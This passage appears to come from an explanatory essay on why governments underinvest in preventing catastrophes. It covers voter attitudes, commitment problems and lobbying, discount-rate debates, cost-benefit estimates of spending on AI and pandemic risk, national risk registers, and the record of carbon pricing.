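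Later researchers have disputed the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. They also described to respondents governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, again found strong support for putting prevention first.

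People may claim in surveys to be more far-sighted than they are when they vote. To check, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures to prevent natural disasters. Voters had approved nine of eleven comparable referendums (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums in general. This is encouraging, but eleven votes is a small sample, and supporters had timed some of them to follow a disaster.

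Both studies could be right. Survey respondents read what the governor had spent, whereas few voters in a real election know how much went on levees. Politicians may not bother to tell them, because legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

Voters may also doubt that prevention works. For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (2023), Hartmann asked people in a part of southern Malawi that floods almost every year to choose between hypothetical candidates for parliament. They favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. But they valued preparedness about as much as effective relief when the description said it had limited the damage. There was some evidence that people who repeatedly read about successful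 preparedness became more willing to reward it.

Evidence from real elections since 2009 is mixed. In Mexico City, neighbourhoods that received a programme to help households withstand water shortages gave more votes to the party in charge of it (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez 2025, *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*). In California, incumbents gained nothing overall when the state temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in wildfire-prone areas. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports modest gains only where insurance had been fairly stable beforehand. Households may have noticed the Mexican programme because it gave them something they could use.

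Living through a disaster does not reliably lead voters to demand prevention. After the German floods of 2021, a survey of more than 600,000 people found that direct exposure to the flooding hardly changed their concern about the climate, according to the JOP blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*. This is evidence against the hope that a warning shot will be enough to bring about reform.

### Impatience or distrust

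If people are impatient, a government can do little except make the benefits arrive sooner, but if they doubt that the benefits will ever arrive, it can try to make its promises more believable. Surveys often fail to distinguish impatience from doubt because, as *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out, later benefits are usually also less certain.

*Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) used an experiment to try to separate impatience from doubt that promised benefits will arrive. Participants read about a reform that would impose immediate costs to prevent a crisis in a public programme. Some were told that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, others in 40. Support was nearly 20 percent higher in the five-year version, Jacobs and Matthews reported on the website Good Authority. Much of the difference came from doubt about whether the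 policy would work over such a long time and whether later politicians would stick to it. They found little evidence that pure impatience played a part.

*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews 2017) reports three further experiments that varied who would carry out a public investment and under what rules. People were more willing to pay when the arrangement made the promised investment credible. In a blog summary, Jacobs and Matthews concluded that taxpayers want "ironclad assurances that public officials will do with public money as they say".

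A promise is hard to make credible when a later government or firm will have reason to break it. This is called the commitment problem. Suppose a government asks a voter for $100 today in return for protection worth $300 in twenty years, and each of the next five governments has a one in five chance of diverting the money. The promise survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the protection has an expected value of about $98, and even a voter who values future benefits as much as present ones would refuse.

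Elected governments do sometimes abandon long-term plans. The US Social Security Act of 1935 was meant to build up a large reserve. Workers began paying into it in 1937, and monthly pensions were to start in 1942. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions up to 1940 and postponed a scheduled tax increase. Both changes were popular, and together they largely ended that plan.

Firms also have difficulty keeping commitments, as Anthropic showed when it weakened its promise to pause. The problem is especially awkward for climate policy, because a company deciding whether to build a low-carbon steelworks needs to know what emitting will cost in twenty or thirty years, and no minister will be in office that long.

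### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

Even a trusted government with patient voters may give way to organised opposition. A safety rule might cost each of five companies $100 million and be worth $20 to each of 100 million citizens, making the total benefit four times the cost. But each company could profitably spend tens of millions of dollars to stop the rule, while a citizen with $20 at stake has little reason even to read about it. Olson's reasoning about large and small groups applies here too, because defeating the rule is a public good for the companies and there are only five of them to share the cost.

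The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. It passed the House by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Firms and other organisations spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) estimated how much each listed firm stood to gain or lose by comparing its share price with the bill's odds on a prediction market. It found that lobbying by the expected losers was more effective than lobbying by the expected winners, and that lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. The exact numbers depend on the model, but the bill was close enough for a shift of that size to matter.

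AI companies and investors have begun to spend on a similar scale. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million committed. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier AI. Technology companies and trade groups also pressed the governor, Kathy Hochul, to weaken the act. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the act in December under a deal that reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. It's hard to say how much the lobbying contributed, since Hochul also wanted the act to resemble California's law.

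Industry sometimes loses. Large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups publicly opposed it, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The companies are also divided; in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Concentrated interests do best on details that few outsiders follow, such as the size of a fine.

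### Governments that paid early

Some elected governments have raised taxes to fund pensions due decades later, so elections do not make prevention impossible. *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (Jacobs, 2016) stresses how much democracies differ in their willingness to invest in the future. Jacobs's earlier book, *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), examines pension policy in Germany, Britain, Canada and the United States to find out why.

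Canada's pension reform is the best example of elected governments acting early. In the mid-1990s official actuaries warned that the national pension fund would run out by 2015 and that contributions would eventually have to exceed 14% of covered earnings. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from 5.6% in 1996 to 9.9% by 2003, far more than current pensions required. They put the surplus under an investment board independent of ministers. Major changes to the plan need the consent of two thirds of the provinces with two thirds of the population, so one government can't easily take the money back.

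The 1983 US pension reform is weaker evidence of foresight, because Congress acted when the main pension fund was months from being unable to pay in full. It brought forward tax increases and raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but the age increase was phased in starting only in 2000.

Jacobs concludes that governments invest when they feel fairly safe from punishment at the next election, expect the policy to bring a large long-term return, and have the institutional capacity to get it past the groups that would bear the cost. Canada's governing Liberals, for example, were safer at the polls because they faced a divided opposition. Pensions are an easier case than climate change or AI, however, because actuaries can predict the number of pensioners quite well and contributors expect to draw a pension themselves.

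Abolishing elections might not cure short-termism, because an autocrat who fears a coup may plan less far ahead than a prime minister. Two cross-country studies give no support to the idea that it would. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change but did not clearly achieve better results on emissions. Marina Povitkina studied 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found lower carbon dioxide emissions in more democratic countries only where corruption was low. Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth or industry.

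Democracies also have an advantage when failure is easy to see. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press, because newspapers report starvation and voters punish governments for it. China's famine of 1958–61 killed tens of millions while officials sent false harvest figures to Beijing. But Sen pointed out that democratic India, which had avoided famine since independence, tolerated everyday hunger that killed huge numbers of people and rarely made the news.

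## How governments count future losses

Even without electoral pressure, governments have to decide how much to spend now to avoid a loss decades away. They usually do this with cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a policy's gains and losses in money and adds them up. Because the gains and losses arrive in different years, officials convert future amounts into present values with a discount rate, which sets how much less a gain or loss counts for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 3%, a loss of $103 next year counts as $100 now.

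### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, and δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which we give people's well-being less weight merely because it comes later. Yearly growth in consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The product ηg discounts future losses on the assumption that our descendants will be richer and will miss a dollar less. If a catastrophe made them poorer, g would be negative and the rule would give their losses more weight.

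Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus of Yale University used δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and g = 2% in 2007, which gives 5.5%. Suppose that climate change will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years. Its present value is:

Stern: $1 trillion ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰ ≈ $249 billion

Nordhaus: $1 trillion ÷ 1.055¹⁰⁰ ≈ $4.7 billion

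A government that used Stern's rate could justify spending about 50 times as much to prevent the loss.

### What divides Stern and Nordhaus

Part of the disagreement is ethical. Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their well-being for less, and Ramsey had called such discounting "ethically indefensible". Stern's 0.1% rate allows only for the chance that humanity will no longer exist, and it implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century.

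Nordhaus objected that the discount rate should match the returns people get on investments. If capital earns 5.5%, a government could invest $4.7 billion in ordinary assets and leave its descendants $1 trillion in a century. Spending $249 billion on a climate project that yields the same $1 trillion would leave them poorer than investing that money would. The argument is strong if the fund stays intact for the whole century, but later governments would be tempted to spend it. Market returns also reflect only the choices of people alive now, and the rich have the most influence on them.

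Nordhaus also argued that Stern's values have absurd consequences. In his example, a flaw in the climate permanently reduces consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards. With η = 1 and δ = 0.1%, those losses add up to about 0.82 units of well-being today, and the present generation should give up 56% of one year's consumption to prevent them. Stern's defenders can reply that nobody can predict a loss that lasts for ever, but the example shows how large a sacrifice a very low δ can require.

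The disagreement is also empirical. Replacing only Nordhaus's δ with Stern's lowers his rate from 5.5% to 4.1%, which is still 2.7 points above Stern's because the two also differ on η and g. Economists have to forecast growth, but they can either estimate η from how people treat risk or choose it as a judgement about how much inequality between generations matters. When Nordhaus put Stern's values into his own climate model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold. It fell back to roughly its original level when he kept Stern's δ but raised η to 3 so that the model again matched market returns.

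Most specialists now favour a discount rate nearer to Stern's. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 of them for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended rate was 2%, which more than three quarters found acceptable.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Weitzman (1998) showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at 1% and about $1 billion at 7%, so its expected value today is $185 billion. The single rate that gives the same value is 1.7%, well below the average of 4%. This equivalent rate is 3.5% for a loss in 10 years and 1.2% for one in 300 years. It falls because at 7% almost nothing remains of a distant loss, so nearly all the expected value comes from the possibility that the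 rate is low.

This argument works only if the uncertainty lasts. If the rate jumped at random every year between 1% and 7%, high and low years would largely cancel out. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead of present values gives a rate that rises over time. He and Weitzman later showed that this conflict disappears once the calculation properly accounts for how rich people will be in each case, and that lasting uncertainty then supports a falling rate.

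### The official rules

The UK discounts future costs and benefits at a rate that falls the further ahead they occur. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate at 3.5% after inflation for short-term proposals. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review published in June 2026, breaks this down into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with η = 1) and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. The rate drops to 3% after 30 years, then falls in steps to 1% after 300 years. For health the rate is 1.5%. The Treasury said it ordered the review because several groups had complained in 2025 that the rate was unfair to projects with benefits far in the future.

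Taken literally, an allowance for catastrophe of 1% a year implies a 63% chance within a century of an event that destroys a project's benefits. Discounting a bridge for this risk makes sense because the bridge may be useless after a catastrophe. But a policy that prevents catastrophes reduces the risk itself, so the same allowance would make the policy look less valuable as the risk, and therefore the need for the policy, increased.

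In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells other agencies how to analyse regulations. Its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, required two discount rates. According to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, the 3% rate represented people's preference for earlier benefits and the 7% rate represented the average pre-tax return on private capital. In 2023, OMB replaced both with 2% and allowed lower rates for the distant future. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded this version in February 2025 and restored the one from 2003. Two months later, OMB's director restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). OMB (2026) still publishes new rates each year, but they apply to leases and cost comparisons, not to regulations or public investment.

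The table shows what the rates imply for the loss of $1 trillion in 100 years.

| Rate | Present value |
|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | $249 billion |
| 2% (US, 2023 guidance, held constant) | $138 billion |
| 3% (US, lower rate since 2025) | $52 billion |
| 3.5%, falling after 30 years (UK) | $51 billion |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus, 2007) | $4.7 billion |
| 7% (US, higher rate since 2025) | $1.2 billion |

The restored American guidance does allow agencies to add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

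US policy on climate damage has changed even more. Officials valued emissions cuts using the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $190 for emissions in 2020, using a discount rate of 2%. The estimate was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. President Trump disbanded the group responsible for the government-wide figure in January 2025. In May, the acting head of OMB's regulatory office told agencies they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases in few cases, if any. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) also limits agencies to considering emissions only as far as the law plainly requires, and normally to counting only effects within the US.

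Clark justified this by citing uncertainty about the climate, economic growth, population and the discount rate itself. However, leaving a harm out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, and uncertainty is no reason to choose zero. For example, Trump administration officials claimed that ending greenhouse gas rules for cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) pointed out in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that this figure includes none of the rules' benefits, and that by one of the EPA's own calculations, repealing them could cost billions.

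The EPA has extended this approach to ordinary air pollution. In January 2026 it stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by cutting fine particles and ozone, though it still counted the cost to industry. The agency says it still considers the health effects (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, said the agency could have published a range of estimates to show the uncertainty, as it had done before.

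### When the worst outcomes dominate

In 2009 Weitzman argued that with climate change the least likely outcomes might matter more than all the others. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let β be a factor slightly below 1 that allows for pure time preference. The amount we should be willing to give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future is

M = β × E[C^(−η)]

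where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" says that M is infinite if the distribution of outcomes has a fat enough tail, which means that the chance of a disaster shrinks too slowly as the disaster gets worse.

Suppose η is 2 and future consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance of falling to a hundredth and a 0.01% chance of falling to a thousandth. An extra unit of consumption would be worth 100 times as much as today in the first case, 10,000 times as much in the second and a million times as much in the third. Multiplying each value by its probability adds 1, 10 and 100 to the average, and if the pattern continues, the sum has no limit. Weitzman thought the risks of climate change might follow such a pattern because the limited record of past climates cannot rule out extreme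 warming.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. An extra unit of consumption has to become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, and a society that believed this would give up nearly everything to avoid the smallest chance of an asteroid strike. He also tried extreme values in his climate model. The economy collapsed only when a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and a failure to cut emissions occurred together, and governments could still start cutting emissions once they saw the warming.

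Weitzman accepted that no society would pay an infinite amount, so the calculation needs a limit, such as a finite value for the survival of civilisation. But the result depends heavily on that limit and nobody knows how to set it, so the theorem is little help in deciding how much to spend. It is more useful as a warning that an estimate based on the most likely outcomes may leave out most of the expected loss.

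### Counting only people alive today

The discount rate matters much less when the danger is close. Raising it from 3% to 7% shrinks the present value of a loss in 100 years by a factor of 45, but that of a loss in ten years by a factor of only about 1.5. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

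They consider only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than is usual for a global catastrophic risk. Combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

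Shulman and Thornley then list measures that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume that these would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To value the lives saved, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they pay $7 million in total for each life saved. This is the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, and it gives:

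0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit at 7%, as if it all came at the end of the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the measures would be worth $517 billion to them alone. With values that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

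The weakest input is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. On their cautious assumptions, one in about 1,600 would be enough to cover the cost, so the argument still holds if their estimate is moderately too high. A large error in the risk estimates would weaken it more. If Ord's figures are ten times too high, the measures would have to remove a third of all the risk to pay for themselves, instead of about 3%.

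The spending on pandemics has a firmer basis. COVID-19 cost the US about $16 trillion by one estimate, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. On the same cautious assumptions, that money is well spent if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. AI safety research could plausibly achieve this, but nobody knows how to check whether a particular grant reduces the risk by that much.

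Shulman and Thornley advise governments against treating the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly important, though people who care mainly about the distant future might want them to. They argue that such a policy would demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. The only extra measures they would add are those that today's citizens willingly fund for their descendants' sake, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

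### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones arrived at much larger sums. He starts from COVID-19, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% risk of death, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

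In Jones's model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and safety until the danger arrives. The best share to spend on safety is roughly

s ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

where W is what the person would pay to remove all the risk that spending can remove, measured in years of income. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, half of it removable. Remaining life at that point is worth about 120 years of consumption, so W is 1% × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6. With ξ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of GDP every year. The approximation breaks down at such a high level, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The exact answer is 15.8%.

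| Change from Jones's main case | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1%, or roughly $300 billion a year for the US, in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%.

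Recommended spending is zero when ξ × T × W is below 1. In the main case the product is 3, so spending drops to zero if either the risk or the effect of spending is less than about a third of what Jones assumes. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament fall on both sides of this threshold. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI specialists' estimate of 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, which justifies a little spending, while the 0.38% from forecasters with strong records comes to about 0.05% per decade, which is too low to justify any.

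We should not take that zero literally. Nobody has measured ξ, and we can infer little about the effect of the next $1 billion from what a whole year's GDP could achieve. The first projects in a young field may be unusually productive, whereas the model assumes that returns decline only gradually. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Both calculations also apply the value of a statistical life to risks much larger than those economists use to estimate it, which are around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times greater, and people cannot pay more than they have. Jones's exact solution accounts for this limit, but simple multiplication does not.

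### Impact statements

These calculations can affect policy only if someone in government is required to make them. John and MacAskill propose posterity impact statements, which are public reports on the long-run effects of any bill with significant consequences beyond the usual two to four years. They are modeled on the environmental impact assessments that many countries already require for projects that might harm the environment.

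A legislature could require a statement of long-term effects for every bill, or let a minority of its members or a court demand one. The closest precedent that John and MacAskill found is a UK bill from Lord Bird, which would have required public bodies to assess the effects of any change in policy or spending over at least 25 years, or explain why they didn't need to. The bill never became law, though Wales places a related duty on public bodies.

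Enforcement could rely on embarrassment, since the opposition would read out the worst findings. John and MacAskill also suggest a tougher version in which legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the damage a bill is likely to do, with any expected benefits reducing the bill's cost. That version would give legislators a strong reason to fight over who makes the estimates. The statements would use zero pure time preference and have no final date. They would still discount future losses, because the growth term in the Ramsey rule remains, and with the UK's values that term gives a rate of 2%.

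Experience with environmental impact statements suggests that the reports could become long without changing many decisions. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, American statements took an average of 4.5 years to complete between 2010 and 2018, and the final versions typically ran to more than 600 pages. The law requires agencies to study the harm but not to choose the least harmful option.

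### National risk assessments

In a national risk assessment, officials list the dangers facing the country and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. The UK has published a National Risk Register since 2008. The 2023 edition briefly described AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops slowly, and left it off the chart of sudden emergencies. In 2025 the government moved the chronic risks to a separate document. An AI takeover therefore has no likelihood or impact score in the register, although an AI failure could develop within days.

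The scoring is also badly suited to extreme risks. The highest impact band starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a large industrial accident gets the same impact score as a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands. Officials estimate likelihood over five years at most, so a danger that grows over decades looks small.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could seriously set back human civilisation worldwide. It required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess such risks and plan how to protect the population. The risks include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and emerging technologies. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment. Its October 2024 report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, found that the risks from AI,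 pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were likely to grow over the next decade, and that AI could make some of the others worse. The act requires a new report only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI.

Mengesha proposes a risk register that would also record what each party intends to do. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company could post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. This addresses a weakness of risk registers, because scoring a risk does not oblige anyone to act on it.

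There is little evidence that any of these assessments has changed spending much. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's register for years. But by June 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the government had fully acted on eight of the 22 lessons from a large exercise in 2016. The American act required reports and plans, not spending on prevention. Congress never approved the largest item in Shulman and Thornley's package, President Biden's request for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats. In April 2025 FEMA announced it was ending its main grant programme for disaster prevention, and 20 states sued to restore it.

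## Carbon prices, liability and insurance

Once a government has estimated the cost of a harm, it can charge that cost to whoever causes it. Arthur Pigou argued for such taxes in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). These taxes suit carbon dioxide, but the danger of an AI model has no unit to tax, so proposals for AI rely mostly on lawsuits and compulsory insurance.

### How a carbon price changes a firm's choice

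Suppose a power plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and each tonne does $100 of damage. The plant could cut the first 300 tonnes for $40 each, the next 300 for $80 each and the last 400 for $150 each. Without a tax, the owner has no financial reason to cut anything. With a tax of $100 per tonne, the owner makes every cut that costs less than $100:

Cost of cutting 600 tonnes: 300 × $40 + 300 × $80 = $36,000

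Tax avoided: 600 × $100 = $60,000

The owner pays $40,000 in tax on the remaining 400 tonnes, because cutting them would cost $60,000. This is also the best result for society, since those last cuts would prevent only $40,000 of damage. The government needs to know the damage per tonne but nothing about the plant's machinery. But if it sets the tax at $20 a tonne, the owner pays the tax and cuts nothing.

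Under a cap with tradable permits, the government sets the total amount of emissions instead of the price. Suppose a second plant also emits 1,000 tonnes but can't cut any for less than $120 a tonne. The government issues permits for 1,400 tonnes, half to each plant. If each plant used only its own permits, each would have to cut 300 tonnes, which would cost the first plant $12,000 and the second $36,000, or $48,000 in total. With trading, the first plant cuts 600 tonnes and sells its 300 spare permits to the second for, say, $100 each. Emissions still fall by 600 tonnes, but the cuts cost only $36,000. A $100 tax would have produced the same cuts.

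A carbon tax fixes the price of emissions, so a wrong guess by the government changes the amount emitted, while a cap fixes the amount and lets the permit price move. After the financial crisis of 2008, European factories produced less and needed fewer permits, and the price in the EU's trading system fell from nearly €30 to below €5 by 2013. The EU has since taken surplus permits off the market.

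### Coverage and price levels

The world's 87 carbon pricing policies cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 per tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Carbon pricing raised more than $107 billion in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. The 2025 revenue equals about $2 for each tonne of the world's emissions, which total roughly 57 billion tonnes a year.

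Carbon prices vary widely. The average in Europe and Central Asia is $68 per tonne, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. But *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) shows that less than 10% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions are priced above $10 per tonne, and less than 0.5% above $100. Median estimates of the damage caused by emissions tend to be more than $100 per tonne.

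A carbon price of $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide makes petrol about 2% more expensive, which drivers would hardly notice amid normal price swings. At $100, the increase is about 15%. Coal is affected much more because burning a tonne of it releases more than two tonnes of carbon dioxide. A $100 carbon price would more than triple the cost of using coal that sells for $100 a tonne.

### What carbon prices have achieved

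*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough review of the evidence. It used machine learning to help search 16,748 articles and found 80 that measured the effect of a carbon price on emissions, covering 21 schemes. Most of these studies estimated what emissions would have been without the price by comparing firms or regions that paid it with similar ones that didn't. The review converted 483 results to percentage differences between actual emissions and estimated emissions without the price, then combined them.

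Seventeen of the schemes produced statistically significant cuts in emissions, ranging from 5% to 21%. The average across all schemes was 10.4%. Because journals are more likely to publish striking results, the reviewers repeated the calculation using only results with enough statistical power to detect a realistic effect. The range fell to 4–15% and the average to 6.8%. Nearly half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving them out hardly changed the average.

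These cuts are small compared with what is needed. If a price covers 29% of global emissions and reduces those emissions by 7 to 10%, the world total falls by 2 to 3%, while UNEP's best pathway requires a 45% cut by 2035.

Higher carbon prices would probably cut emissions more, although the evidence in the review doesn't confirm this. China's regional pilot schemes charged less than $8 per tonne and cut emissions by 13.1%, whereas the EU's system charged about $20 and cut them by 7.3%, but cutting emissions may have been cheaper in China. Prices within each scheme had changed little, so the data reflect differences between countries more than the effect of raising a price. Fewer than ten studies covered schemes with an average price above $30. Research on ordinary fuel prices is more informative. In that research, a 1% price increase reduces fuel use by 0.31 to 0.85% in the long run, so the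 15% rise in petrol prices from a $100 carbon price would reduce petrol use by roughly 5 to 13%.

Jessica Green was more sceptical in *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021), putting typical cuts at 0 to 2% a year. The two reviews may disagree less than they seem to, because a cut of 1% a year adds up to about 7% after seven years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues also criticise Green for summarising the studies without a formal method of combining them.

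### Why governments repeal carbon prices

Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 per tonne in July 2012. Before the 2010 election, the prime minister, Julia Gillard, had promised that there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. Her opponent Tony Abbott promised to abolish the carbon price, won the 2013 election, and had it repealed in July 2014, even though it came with compensation for households. The Treasury had expected the average household to pay A$9.90 a week in higher prices and receive A$10.10 in tax cuts and benefits.

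Canada's federal charge on fuel started at C$20 per tonne in 2019 and reached C$80 in April 2024, or about 18 cents per litre of petrol, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A eulogy for carbon pricing and what comes next*. The government returned the revenue to households in the provinces where it was collected. By one estimate, 80% of households got back more than they paid. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax" while inflation was squeezing household budgets, and Prime Minister Mark Carney dropped the charge (Environmental Health News' *Canada and Germany show how backlash can sink poorly framed carbon pricing*). New regulations set it to zero from 1 April 2025 (EY's *Canada is eliminating consumer carbon tax* (2025)). Carney's government kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters.

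Drivers who receive a rebate still save money by burning less fuel. A driver who buys 2,000 litres a year pays C$360 in carbon charges at 18 cents per litre. Using 500 litres less saves C$90 of that, plus the cost of the fuel, and the rebate stays the same because it doesn't depend on how much the driver buys. Many Canadians never understood this, according to Resources for the Future's *The End of Canada's Carbon Price, with Aaron Cosbey*. The campaign group Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, in *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate*, blames the government for hiding the rebate in annual tax forms until 2021 and then sending payments without a clear label.

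Better publicity for the rebates might not have been enough to build support for the carbon price. In July 2019, just after the first rebates, only 55% of surveyed Ontario residents knew they had received one. Later that year, researchers showed a random half of their respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan how much their household actually received. Support for the carbon price didn't rise, and people who saw the figure became more likely to think they were losing money. Party loyalty predicted opinions far better than the size of the rebate. In Switzerland, which pays its rebate as a discount on health insurance, similar information increased support for the existing tax, but not for a higher one.

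These surveys ended in 2020, when Canada's carbon price was still low, so they can't show what clearer payments over several years would have done. But they give little reason to think that a rebate can protect a carbon price from an opposition party determined to repeal it. The better argument for rebates is fairness. *From Rebate to Rate Cut* (Shiell and Dahir, 2025) finds that low-income households lost out after Canada ended its rebate and cut income tax.

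Permit systems may be safer politically because consumers pay for them indirectly, through the price of electricity and goods. They raised over $80 billion in 2025, compared with $27 billion from carbon taxes. Industry can still object that factories will move to countries without a carbon price, which is why the EU has begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making some goods.

### Liability when there is nothing to meter

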